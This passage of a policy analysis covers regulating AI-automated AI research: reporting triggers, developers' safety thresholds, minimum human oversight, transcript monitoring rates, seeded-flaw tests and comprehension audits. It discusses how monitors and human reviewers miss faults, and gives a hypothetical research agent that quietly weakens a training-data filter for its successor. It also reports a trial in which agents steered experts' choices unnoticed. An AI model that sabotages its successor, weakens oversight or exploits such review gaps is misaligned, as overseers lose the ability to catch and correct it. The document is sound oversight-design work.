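Tiered reporting also needs a rule for when a company returns to a lower tier. If monthly reports began when the share reached 25% and ended whenever it fell below 25%, a company near that level might switch back and forth every quarter. Ending them only when the share fell below 20% would prevent this.

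### Level, rate of change or several measures

On the six-month curve above, a regulator reading the AI-led share every quarter would see 1%, 6%, 26%, 67% and 92%. A trigger set at 50% would fire on the fourth reading. A trigger for any rise of more than ten percentage points in a quarter would fire on the third, and a trigger for any doubling would fire on the second.

Rate-of-change triggers therefore give earlier warning, but a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% would set one off needlessly. The ten-point trigger would also stop firing after the share reached 92%, because the share could not rise another ten points, while a level trigger would stay on.

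A change in method can also look like a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up in its progress at 1.5 or more, about six weeks before METR's estimate of 1.9. Part of this apparently steep rise came from METR's inclusion of unreleased models. A rate trigger should compare only figures that the company has calculated in the same way.

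Level triggers also have to account for uncertainty. Suppose a law set a trigger at 2, which lies inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The trigger would have fired if the upper end of the interval had to reach 2, but not if the central estimate or the lower end did. The harms of triggering wrongly and of failing to trigger suggest using the upper end for light duties and the lower end for a pause. A statute that sets the trigger at 2 without specifying which figure must reach it leaves the company and the regulator to argue over whether it has been met.

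Combining measures can reduce either kind of error. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work. Either change alone might be harmless, but together they would be a serious concern.

Suppose each of two measures gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases and misses 20% of dangerous ones, and that their errors are unrelated. If both must fire, false alarms fall to 1% but misses rise to 36%. If either is enough, misses fall to 4% but false alarms rise to 19%. A law could therefore require a notice when either measure fires and an audit only when both do. In practice, combining the measures would help less than this, because both would probably rely on the same company's records and share some errors.

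### The companies' own thresholds

Several developers' safety policies already include thresholds for research automation. METR's compendium *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with safety policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible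 that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, a company's effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Crossing this threshold does not commit Anthropic to a pause. It plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for threats, to carry out ambitious security research, and to test its models' alignment more systematically. At least one outside reviewer would receive its reports on this work. Anthropic also suggests that thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter duties, may be sensible.

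The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in METR's compendium has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. High models need safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical models need safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release them.

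The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The lower level is reached when the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The higher level is reached when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost.

These thresholds differ so much that a regulator relying on them would apply a different rule to each of the three companies. A company working twice as fast because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's lower one, but would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up at OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind also decides for itself what counts as "substantially."

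Current law does little to align developers' thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose the levels. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must set measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so there is always a next tier to watch for.

### Anthropic's statements to investors

Anthropic's own experience has become a test of its threshold. On 26 October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording then changed. On 2 November Anthropic added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold.

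Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, relays a Financial Times story that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with acknowledged uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model.

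Outside experts had also found the case close. Zinner reports that METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's later assessment that the company had already crossed it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about its findings.

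The words "or expect" allowed Anthropic to act before the benchmark trend was beyond doubt, which is useful in a trigger because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. But such a trigger depends on forecasts, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's. The filing doesn't name the future models or give the size of the acceleration, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic had it redact. A regulator using a similar trigger would need to see the forecasts and later compare them with what happened.

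Anthropic had some reason to be candid, because American companies are liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. A developer that isn't selling shares doesn't face that pressure. In November Anthropic was still working out what meeting the threshold should mean in practice. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it was also considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. A statute should set out the consequences of meeting a threshold before any developer meets it.

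### Researchers' doubts about red lines

Some researchers doubt that fixed thresholds can work. Field and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers about "red lines", which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the group was split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

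One problem is defining the trigger, because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion, as one forecasting researcher put it. A score on a coding test is easy to check, but a model could pass the test without being able to run a research programme. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger but much harder to measure. Anthropic's threshold describes the worrying outcome quite well, but experts with access to internal data disagreed about whether the company had met it.

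Participants also worried about enforcement. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. Another concern was that a threshold set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would not help. One participant expected that any capability threshold chosen now might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" once AI reached it.

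Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and one explicitly preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to hard red lines. Their objections therefore apply most strongly to automatic pauses and much less to a notice or an extra report, because a badly chosen level wastes little in those cases. A former researcher at a frontier company also saw an advantage in crude rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

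The interviews are more useful for understanding the arguments than for measuring how many people hold each view. Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and one author developed the categories for the answers. The interviews also took place before the Hugging Face attack and before any company had reported that AI was leading a quarter of its research. Some participants may have changed their minds since, in either direction.

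### When companies aim at the number

A trigger can make a measure less accurate by giving companies a reason to stay below it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose an audit becomes compulsory when AI leads 50% of a company's research, and AI leads 60 of its 100 projects. On 15 of those 60, the company asks engineers to step in twice and choose between options an agent has prepared. It then classifies those 15 projects as collaborations and reports 45%, avoiding the audit even though the agents do almost the same work as before.

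Readings that cluster just below a trigger are a warning sign, so a regulator that receives 1.97 from a company with a trigger at 2 should examine the calculation. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from Anthropic's private August figures. That value isn't evidence of manipulation, and Anthropic later announced voluntarily that it had met its threshold.

Auditors could regrade a random sample of projects, and a law could require some audits at random, regardless of the figures companies report. It also helps to attach only light duties to figures that companies can easily adjust. Few companies would rearrange 15 projects to avoid a monthly form, but many might do so to avoid a six-week pause. An auditor's finding is therefore a safer trigger for a pause than a self-reported percentage.

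### Who should be able to change the levels

Any level chosen now will probably need changing. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

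This is fast, but it also lets a company relax its own commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone, but that is a reason to give the decision to someone with authority over all the competitors.

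Writing the levels into a statute would do this and would make them hard for a company or a hostile official to change, but it would also make them slow to correct. On the S-curve above, the AI-led share rises from 1% to 92% in a year, and many bills take longer than that to pass.

A legislature can instead delegate the choice. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. American rule-making can be slower, as the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 reporting rule showed. Delegation also gives officials more room for favouritism. A statute could limit this by setting a range, such as 10% to 40% for an audit trigger, and letting the agency choose a single level within it for every covered developer.

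Yearly review, which California already requires for SB 53's definitions, provides a regular chance to correct mistakes. It is too slow by itself, since on that S-curve the figure could rise from 1% at one review to 92% at the next. A law could require an extra review whenever a leading developer's figure doubled or a company changed how it calculated its figure. California's department can also only recommend changes, so even a good review may not lead to any.

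Automatic expiry, under which a trigger level lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, answers Ball's worry about locking in a bad rule. But it gives companies a reason to delay renewal, and a trigger could lapse just as automation was speeding up. Given both risks, the law could treat duties differently. The power to order a pause could expire after, say, two years, because using it wrongly would be very harmful. Notices and regular reports could continue until repealed, so that the legislature would have current figures when deciding whether to renew the pause power.

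## What minimum of human involvement could be required

The SAFE AI Act would let officials require human oversight of automated research. Such a rule has to specify what the people must do, because "human oversight" could mean a scientist spending a week checking an agent's experiment or a manager approving forty requests in a morning.

A law could set four minimums, alone or together. A person might have to approve certain decisions, review a set share of the AI systems' work, be able to stop that work within a set time, or be able to explain it.

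| Minimum | What the company would record | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves certain decisions | Who approved, what they read, whether an agent wrote the recommendation, how often people refused | Managers sign whatever the agents recommend |
| People review a set share of the work | What they read, who or what selected it, how long they took, what they found | Reviewers skim, or the company fills the quota with easy cases |
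| A person can stop the work within a set time | Times of the agent's action, the alert, the start of review and the fix | Staff close alerts without investigating, or the company sets its monitors to raise fewer |
| Someone can explain the work | Questions, answers and grades from unaided questioning | Staff memorize a summary that an agent wrote |

These minimums guard against different failures. Suppose model A, the in-house research agent from the earlier example, weakens a filter on model B's training data in March. A reviewer who reads the change then could catch it, but a manager who approves B's training run in June may never hear about it. Being able to stop A quickly helps only once somebody has noticed the problem, and an engineer who can explain how the filter works is more likely to notice.

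Requiring human approval of every action is probably the least useful minimum. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. People seem to give up routine approvals as they learn the tool and step in when something looks wrong. In another analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If a law required a person to sign off on every decision about how to do the work, the signatures would mostly be a formality.

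### How much of the agents' work people read

The 100,000 or so transcripts (records of agent activity) that Anthropic's monitors flag each week are one or two in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues use those two figures to estimate the total:

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million, or 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week.

The 50 or so transcripts that people read are therefore one in every 2,000 of those flagged, and one in every one to two million overall. The same report estimates that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions went on to further review. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because a person doesn't necessarily read the whole of every session that goes to review.

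The Anthropic figures cover its most-used internal platform and one kind of review, in which staff look for dangerous behaviour in transcripts that a monitor has already flagged. They show that this safeguard is almost entirely automated. People may still see more than a millionth of what agents do, because the figures leave out engineers who read code changes before accepting them and researchers who check surprising results.

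Whether 50 transcripts are too few depends on how the company picks them. AI systems filter and summarize the flagged transcripts before a person sees any. Suppose 100 of a week's transcripts contain something serious and the monitors flag 90 of them. If staff drew their 50 at random from the 100,000 flags, they would find a serious one about once every 22 weeks. If the filter ranked the flags perfectly, all 50 would be serious. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summarizing and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

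Requiring people to read a fixed share of everything would not work. One per cent of 50 million weekly transcripts is 500,000. Reading them at five minutes each would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, and Anthropic's entire staff is a little over 3,500, according to Inc. Russia. A minimum share makes more sense for a small category of important work. Changes to the training process are a good candidate, and Charnock and colleagues want companies to report the share of them that a human expert reviews.

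Requiring people to read a small random sample of unflagged transcripts would also be worthwhile, because nothing else reveals what the monitors overlook. The sample would find common problems but miss rare ones. If people read 3,000 random transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was bad. With 50 million transcripts a week, that could still leave up to 50,000 bad ones each week.

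### How quickly a person can step in

A time limit needs a clear start and end. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The company would still have complied with a rule requiring it to "respond to alerts within 30 minutes".

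Pistillo and colleagues would therefore add up the time from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to the review, and from the review to the fix. Anthropic has disclosed that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. That may be fast enough to spot a recurring problem in a model's behavior, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is altering a training run.

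Averages can also hide how staff handle a surge in alerts. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and staff kept reading 50 transcripts a week, they would need 100 weeks to review them all. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company would speed up in an emergency, but nobody knows by how much. A regulator could find out by requiring occasional unannounced drills with a burst of artificial alerts.

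A company can shorten its response time by making its monitors less sensitive, so the response time means little without the number of alerts. According to Engadget, Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often monitors flag something. Together, those figures would reveal this tactic, but not whether the reviewers catch anything.

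### Decisions reserved for people

A non-delegable decision is one that a company or a law reserves for a human. The leading companies haven't made clear which decisions they will keep in human hands as agents improve. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering mandatory human approval of "certain decisions" and didn't specify them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that CAISSI write a common list. Their candidates include:

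- starting a costly training run or scaling up an experiment;
- choosing which version of a model to build on;
- deploying a model inside or outside the company;
- weakening the oversight of agents;
- continuing, delaying or pausing work after a risk assessment;
- retiring or replacing a model.

Human involvement is probably most important in decisions to weaken oversight. Such a change costs no money, can look like routine maintenance, and makes every later mistake harder to find. Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which companies already use to report on automation, includes deciding which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

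Pistillo and colleagues also give shutting down agents or training runs as an example of a decision to reserve for people. But if only a person may stop a run, an agent can continue to do damage until someone reviews the alert. A law could instead let automated monitors pause work at once and require a person to approve the restart. The company should then report the pauses and the alerts that AI systems resolved on their own, since a faulty monitor could also hold up safety research.

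If a person must approve any experiment above a certain amount of computing power, agents could run hundreds of smaller ones without approval that together use much more. A cap on the total computing power agents may use between approvals would address this.

In an October 2026 paper on automated AI research, Gopal Sarma and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argue that how much oversight an agent needs should depend partly on how autonomous it is. Pistillo and colleagues draw on this paper and combine autonomy with access, meaning the computing power, training runs and test suites that an agent, or a group of agents working together, can use without asking. Access matters because an agent that designs new models and helps to test them could shape its own successor, while one that makes code run faster on a chip can do limited harm however independently it works.

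A rule could base the required human involvement on how much an agent can affect the next model. Spot checks might be enough for a highly autonomous agent that can't affect it. An agent that can change the next model's reward signal would need a person's approval before doing so, even if engineers otherwise direct it closely.

A short list of decisions reserved for humans is better than a long one, because an executive can study three decisions a month but not three hundred. Pistillo and colleagues would also have companies describe any case in which an agent made a reserved decision. It is harder to show that the people approving these decisions use their own judgement.

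### Whether approval reflects a person's own judgement

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that article.

Researchers recruited 61 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. Fifty worked with Claude Code and eleven chose to work without an agent, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report. Each analyst had about an hour to estimate what an advisory programme had achieved for the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend expanding or ending it.

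The analysts faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to count. Each had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which one the analyst's agent would favour, without the analyst's knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

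The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without its influence. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

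The effect on that final recommendation was weaker. When the agent leaned towards expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it leaned against. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this result narrowly missed conventional statistical significance in the main model (p = 0.069). The recommendation depended more on the numbers the analysis produced, which perhaps left less room for persuasion. The trial was also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

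Both options were reasonable, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. Someone with no strong view may sensibly accept a good argument. The trial therefore doesn't show that experts would approve a bad proposal. It is still worrying for research direction, because choosing what to study next usually means choosing between several defensible options. An agent with a consistent preference could steer a whole research programme without making any error that a reviewer could catch.

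TecnoAndroid describes another experiment, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. Deliberately wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy to about a third of its level without AI and almost doubled people's confidence. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones helped only slightly. Approving a training run in one's own field differs greatly from answering questions in an experiment, but expertise may give less protection than one would hope. The Transmitter recounts a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, in which the six most skilled found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when software assisted them.

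Heavy use of AI may also leave people less able to judge its work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The participants were learners, so the result may not carry over to senior engineers working on systems they built themselves. But as agents write more of the code, senior engineers are increasingly new to it too. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

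One possible safeguard is to have the person responsible write down a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Given the 60% switching rate, this probably wouldn't stop people from deferring, but it would record how often they changed their minds and in which direction. Accountability may help more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked the machine's advice more thoroughly. A signature creates accountability only if someone might later ask the signatory to defend the decision.

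### Planting faults to test the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report planted-fault figures, which would come from seeded-flaw tests. In these tests, an examiner hides known faults, such as a code change with a back door, in the agents' work and counts how many go undetected.

American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays that airport screeners are checking. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions. Both tests have a right answer. This is also true of a test that uses a planted back door, but less true of one that uses a subtly bad research plan.

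Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has run tests of this kind on automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human review that follows.

The number of planted faults matters as much as the score. Suppose reviewers catch all 60 faults in a test. If they really missed 5% of faults, the chance of catching 60 in a row would be

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%.

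Reviewers with a true miss rate of about 5% could still catch all 60 planted faults, though this is unlikely. To bring the upper limit on the true miss rate down to 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. If they missed three out of 60, the true rate could be as high as 12%. A company could plant 300 faults a year at about six a week, which is manageable for code review.

The test also has to cover the whole process, because how people and monitors work together can matter more than how good each of them is. Suppose monitors miss 10% of faults and people miss 20% of those they see. If people read all the work and their errors are independent of the monitors' errors, only 2% of faults get past both. If people read only what the monitors flag, they never see the 10% that the monitors miss, and they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the other 90%, so 28% of faults are missed in total. Staff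 who read only flagged transcripts therefore can't be the last line of defence against what monitors miss, which is how Pistillo and colleagues describe human reviewers.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing reserved decisions by planting flawed recommendations and counting how many the responsible people reject. This would be a good test of rubber-stamping, but the sample would be small because a company may start only a few very large training runs a year. If an executive rejected all five planted proposals, the true miss rate could still be about 45%.

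A company could make these tests too easy by planting obvious faults or warning its staff, so outsiders should write at least some of the faults and base them on real failures. Even without a warning, Pistillo and colleagues expect the results to overstate how well reviewers perform, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Someone also has to keep a sealed list of the planted faults and remove them all afterwards, so that they don't damage the next model.

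### Asking people to explain the work

Planted faults show whether reviewers notice a problem, but not whether anyone understands the system as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding with comprehension audits, which resemble the oral defence of a thesis.

The audit covers a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. One contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, no matter how much the agents did.

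Auditors follow the company's research and choose contributions that are important or show signs that nobody read them closely, or they choose at random. They then study the code, the results and the records of decisions. The team hears about the audit only when the meeting is being scheduled, and the meeting follows too soon for anyone to cram for it.

**Oral examination.** Auditors question the team for perhaps 90 minutes about what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. They follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. The team may use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors want to know what people understood when they approved the work, so contributors must disclose anything they have learned since.

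How well contributors must understand the work depends on the subject. They need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain what happens inside the model beyond what the field as a whole understands. Team members can share this knowledge between them, as long as someone can answer questions on each important point.

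**Grade and pause.** The team passes, passes on conditions or fails. A single critical gap means it fails. The company must then pause any release that depends on the contribution, including release for internal use, until auditors have verified that the team has closed the gap. If the meeting is not held on time, the company must pause the same releases until it takes place.

The team or its managers can appeal the result to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to study. The pause stays in force during the appeal.

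Bodkin and colleagues want individuals to face no discipline, so that people will admit what they don't know. That protection may be hard to maintain when one engineer's answer has just delayed a release.

A company can find a widespread problem by auditing a random sample of contributions. If the team fails to understand 10% of contributions, 22 random audits have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9^22) of finding at least one that it doesn't understand.

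| Share of contributions not understood | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The table's figures hold only if auditors always recognize a lack of understanding. If they recognized it only 70% of the time, 22 audits would have about an 80% chance of finding a case, and the company would need 32 to get back to 90%. Even passing all 22 audits would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 13%.

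Auditing seems to require a modest amount of work, though nobody has tried a pilot at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months and use about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. They don't yet know whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade, and want a pilot to measure this, among other things.

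An engineer may pass a comprehension audit because they understand the code very well, and still overlook clever sabotage in it. Comprehension audits are therefore better combined with tests that use planted faults, since a team could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Signs of thinner review in open-source projects

Frontier companies don't publish how closely their staff read agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues instead studied open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Their data cover 224 organizations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter.

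The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code at the end of the period than at the start. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, the same share as in 2024. For changes with detectable AI use, the share was usually about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For the 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes, down from about half.

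The number of review comments per thousand lines also fell, to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention, but the rate would have fallen to 35% if reviewers had written as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as they used to, but on much more code. Either way, the result for safety is much the same, because each line gets less scrutiny.

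Fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved, or that automated checks now handle the trivial points. Open-source volunteers also have different incentives from a company's paid engineers. The data are a good reason to require frontier companies to report similar figures, but we can't tell from them what those figures would be.

### Whether human review is worth the delay

The main objection to all four minimums is that people are slow. Claude sessions at Anthropic already spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Inc. Russia also reports Anthropic's estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working hours to read everything their agents produce in a day.

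How much a required human step delays a company depends on where the step is. Suppose a company starts four large training runs a year and spends three days deciding on each. Even if all other work stopped during those days, it would lose 12 days, or about 3% of the year. Requiring a person to approve each of several thousand small experiments would take far more time and make the approvals worse. The 80% figure is a reason to choose the steps carefully, but it overstates the loss, since a person may leave one session waiting while directing several others.

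The more serious objection is that people may be worse than AI at reviewing changes. A tired engineer reading the hundredth change of the day could easily miss a fault that an AI reviewer would find. A system's reliability adds to the problem. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia warns that when a system works well for months, staff learn that checking rarely changes anything, yet everyone expects them to step in when it fails.

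Nobody can say with confidence that AI reviewers catch more faults than human reviewers, because no company has published how many planted faults its human reviewers catch. The Anthropic trial provides little evidence either. According to Mediafax, three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 without one. The analysts with an agent also finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the others. But those who chose to work alone had less experience on average, so the comparison proves little, and it concerns doing the work rather than reviewing it.

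Human reviewers could still be worth having even if AI reviewers catch more faults. An AI reviewer may share blind spots with the agents it checks, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways. Suppose the AI catches 95 of 100 planted faults and a person catches only 60. If the person reads the work independently and makes unrelated mistakes, they will find about three of the five faults that the AI missed. But they will only add delay if they catch just the easy faults that the AI has already found. A seeded-flaw test that gave the same faults to AI reviewers, to people and to both together would show which is true at a particular company.

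A regulator could therefore wait until companies have run such tests before setting the share of work that people must review, and later lower it for any kind of work where people turned out to add nothing. The case for reserving a few decisions for people doesn't depend on who finds more faults. Bodkin and colleagues argue that human oversight should remain compulsory until there is a strong safety case for doing without it, and that approval means little if the person giving it doesn't understand the system. A regulator could keep the list of reserved decisions short and make it a real possibility that the people who made them will have to explain them unaided. This would take little of a company's time and would be harder to satisfy with a signature than a rule that a human must be "in the loop".

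## Who should check what developers report

The reports and thresholds discussed so far depend on figures that only the developer holds. If no outsider can check them, a careless or dishonest report looks the same as an accurate one. The value of a check depends largely on who pays for it, who picks the checker and who can read the findings.

A company could hire its own auditor, as the signatories of the White House Accord have promised to do. State officials could instead assign an auditor to each company. A government could license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to do the checking. Or government evaluators could work inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act would require. METR's current position at Anthropic mixes these arrangements, so it has its own row in the table below. Where a proposal doesn't say who pays, the table gives the most likely answer.

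| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | What the checker sees | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company (White House Accord; Illinois from 2028) | The company | The company | What the contract and any law allow | Under the Accord, a committee of the company's board; in Illinois, regulators and the public, with redactions |
| Auditor assigned by the state (an option in California's November report) | The company, through fees | State officials | What the law makes the company open | State regulators |
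| Licensed verification organization (California's SB 813 and November report; FRONTIER Act) | The company | The company, from the licensed bodies | Under the November report, enough of the models to test them | The company and, under the November report, state regulators without redactions |
| Government evaluators inside the company (SAFE AI Act) | Taxpayers, unless the law sets a fee | The government | Models before internal and external deployment | The government |
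| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | The public, with redactions |

A state could license auditors and also assign them to companies. A licence shows that an auditor is competent, but a company that chooses its own auditor can still pick the most lenient of those with a licence.

### California's auditor laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that one of the laws, AB 1405, bars anyone in California from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 unless they have registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must describe their procedures and keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or take a job in which a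 financial or other interest could be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state recognizes some auditors as independent verification organizations. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. The main incentive is legal, since an audit under one of the laws can help reduce a company's liability for harm caused by AI, according to Mondaq.

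The register may not cover firms that audit research automation. It applies to audits of the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law, and no California law requires a developer to measure how much of its research is done by AI systems.

In Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, Newsom moved some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. He also told state agencies to recommend how the law could require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, as CalMatters reports.

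The agencies' November report proposes compulsory verification. The state would set baseline standards, and independent bodies would test companies against them throughout training, development and deployment, according to the announcement in Random Lengths News. These bodies would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise. According to CalMatters, the report also suggests that the state consider having officials assign evaluations, so that companies no longer hire their own auditors.

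The same report proposes funding a public computing programme with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. The surcharge would make each extra hour of auditing more expensive, so a company that could decide how much auditing to buy would have a reason to buy less. A flat levy on every covered developer could raise the same money without discouraging auditing.

### Illinois and the federal proposals

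The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 probably won't cover the share of research led by AI unless the developer's own framework includes a commitment to track it.

The federal proposals differ most in how independent the checker is from the company. The Accord's auditors answer to the company's board, while the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government.

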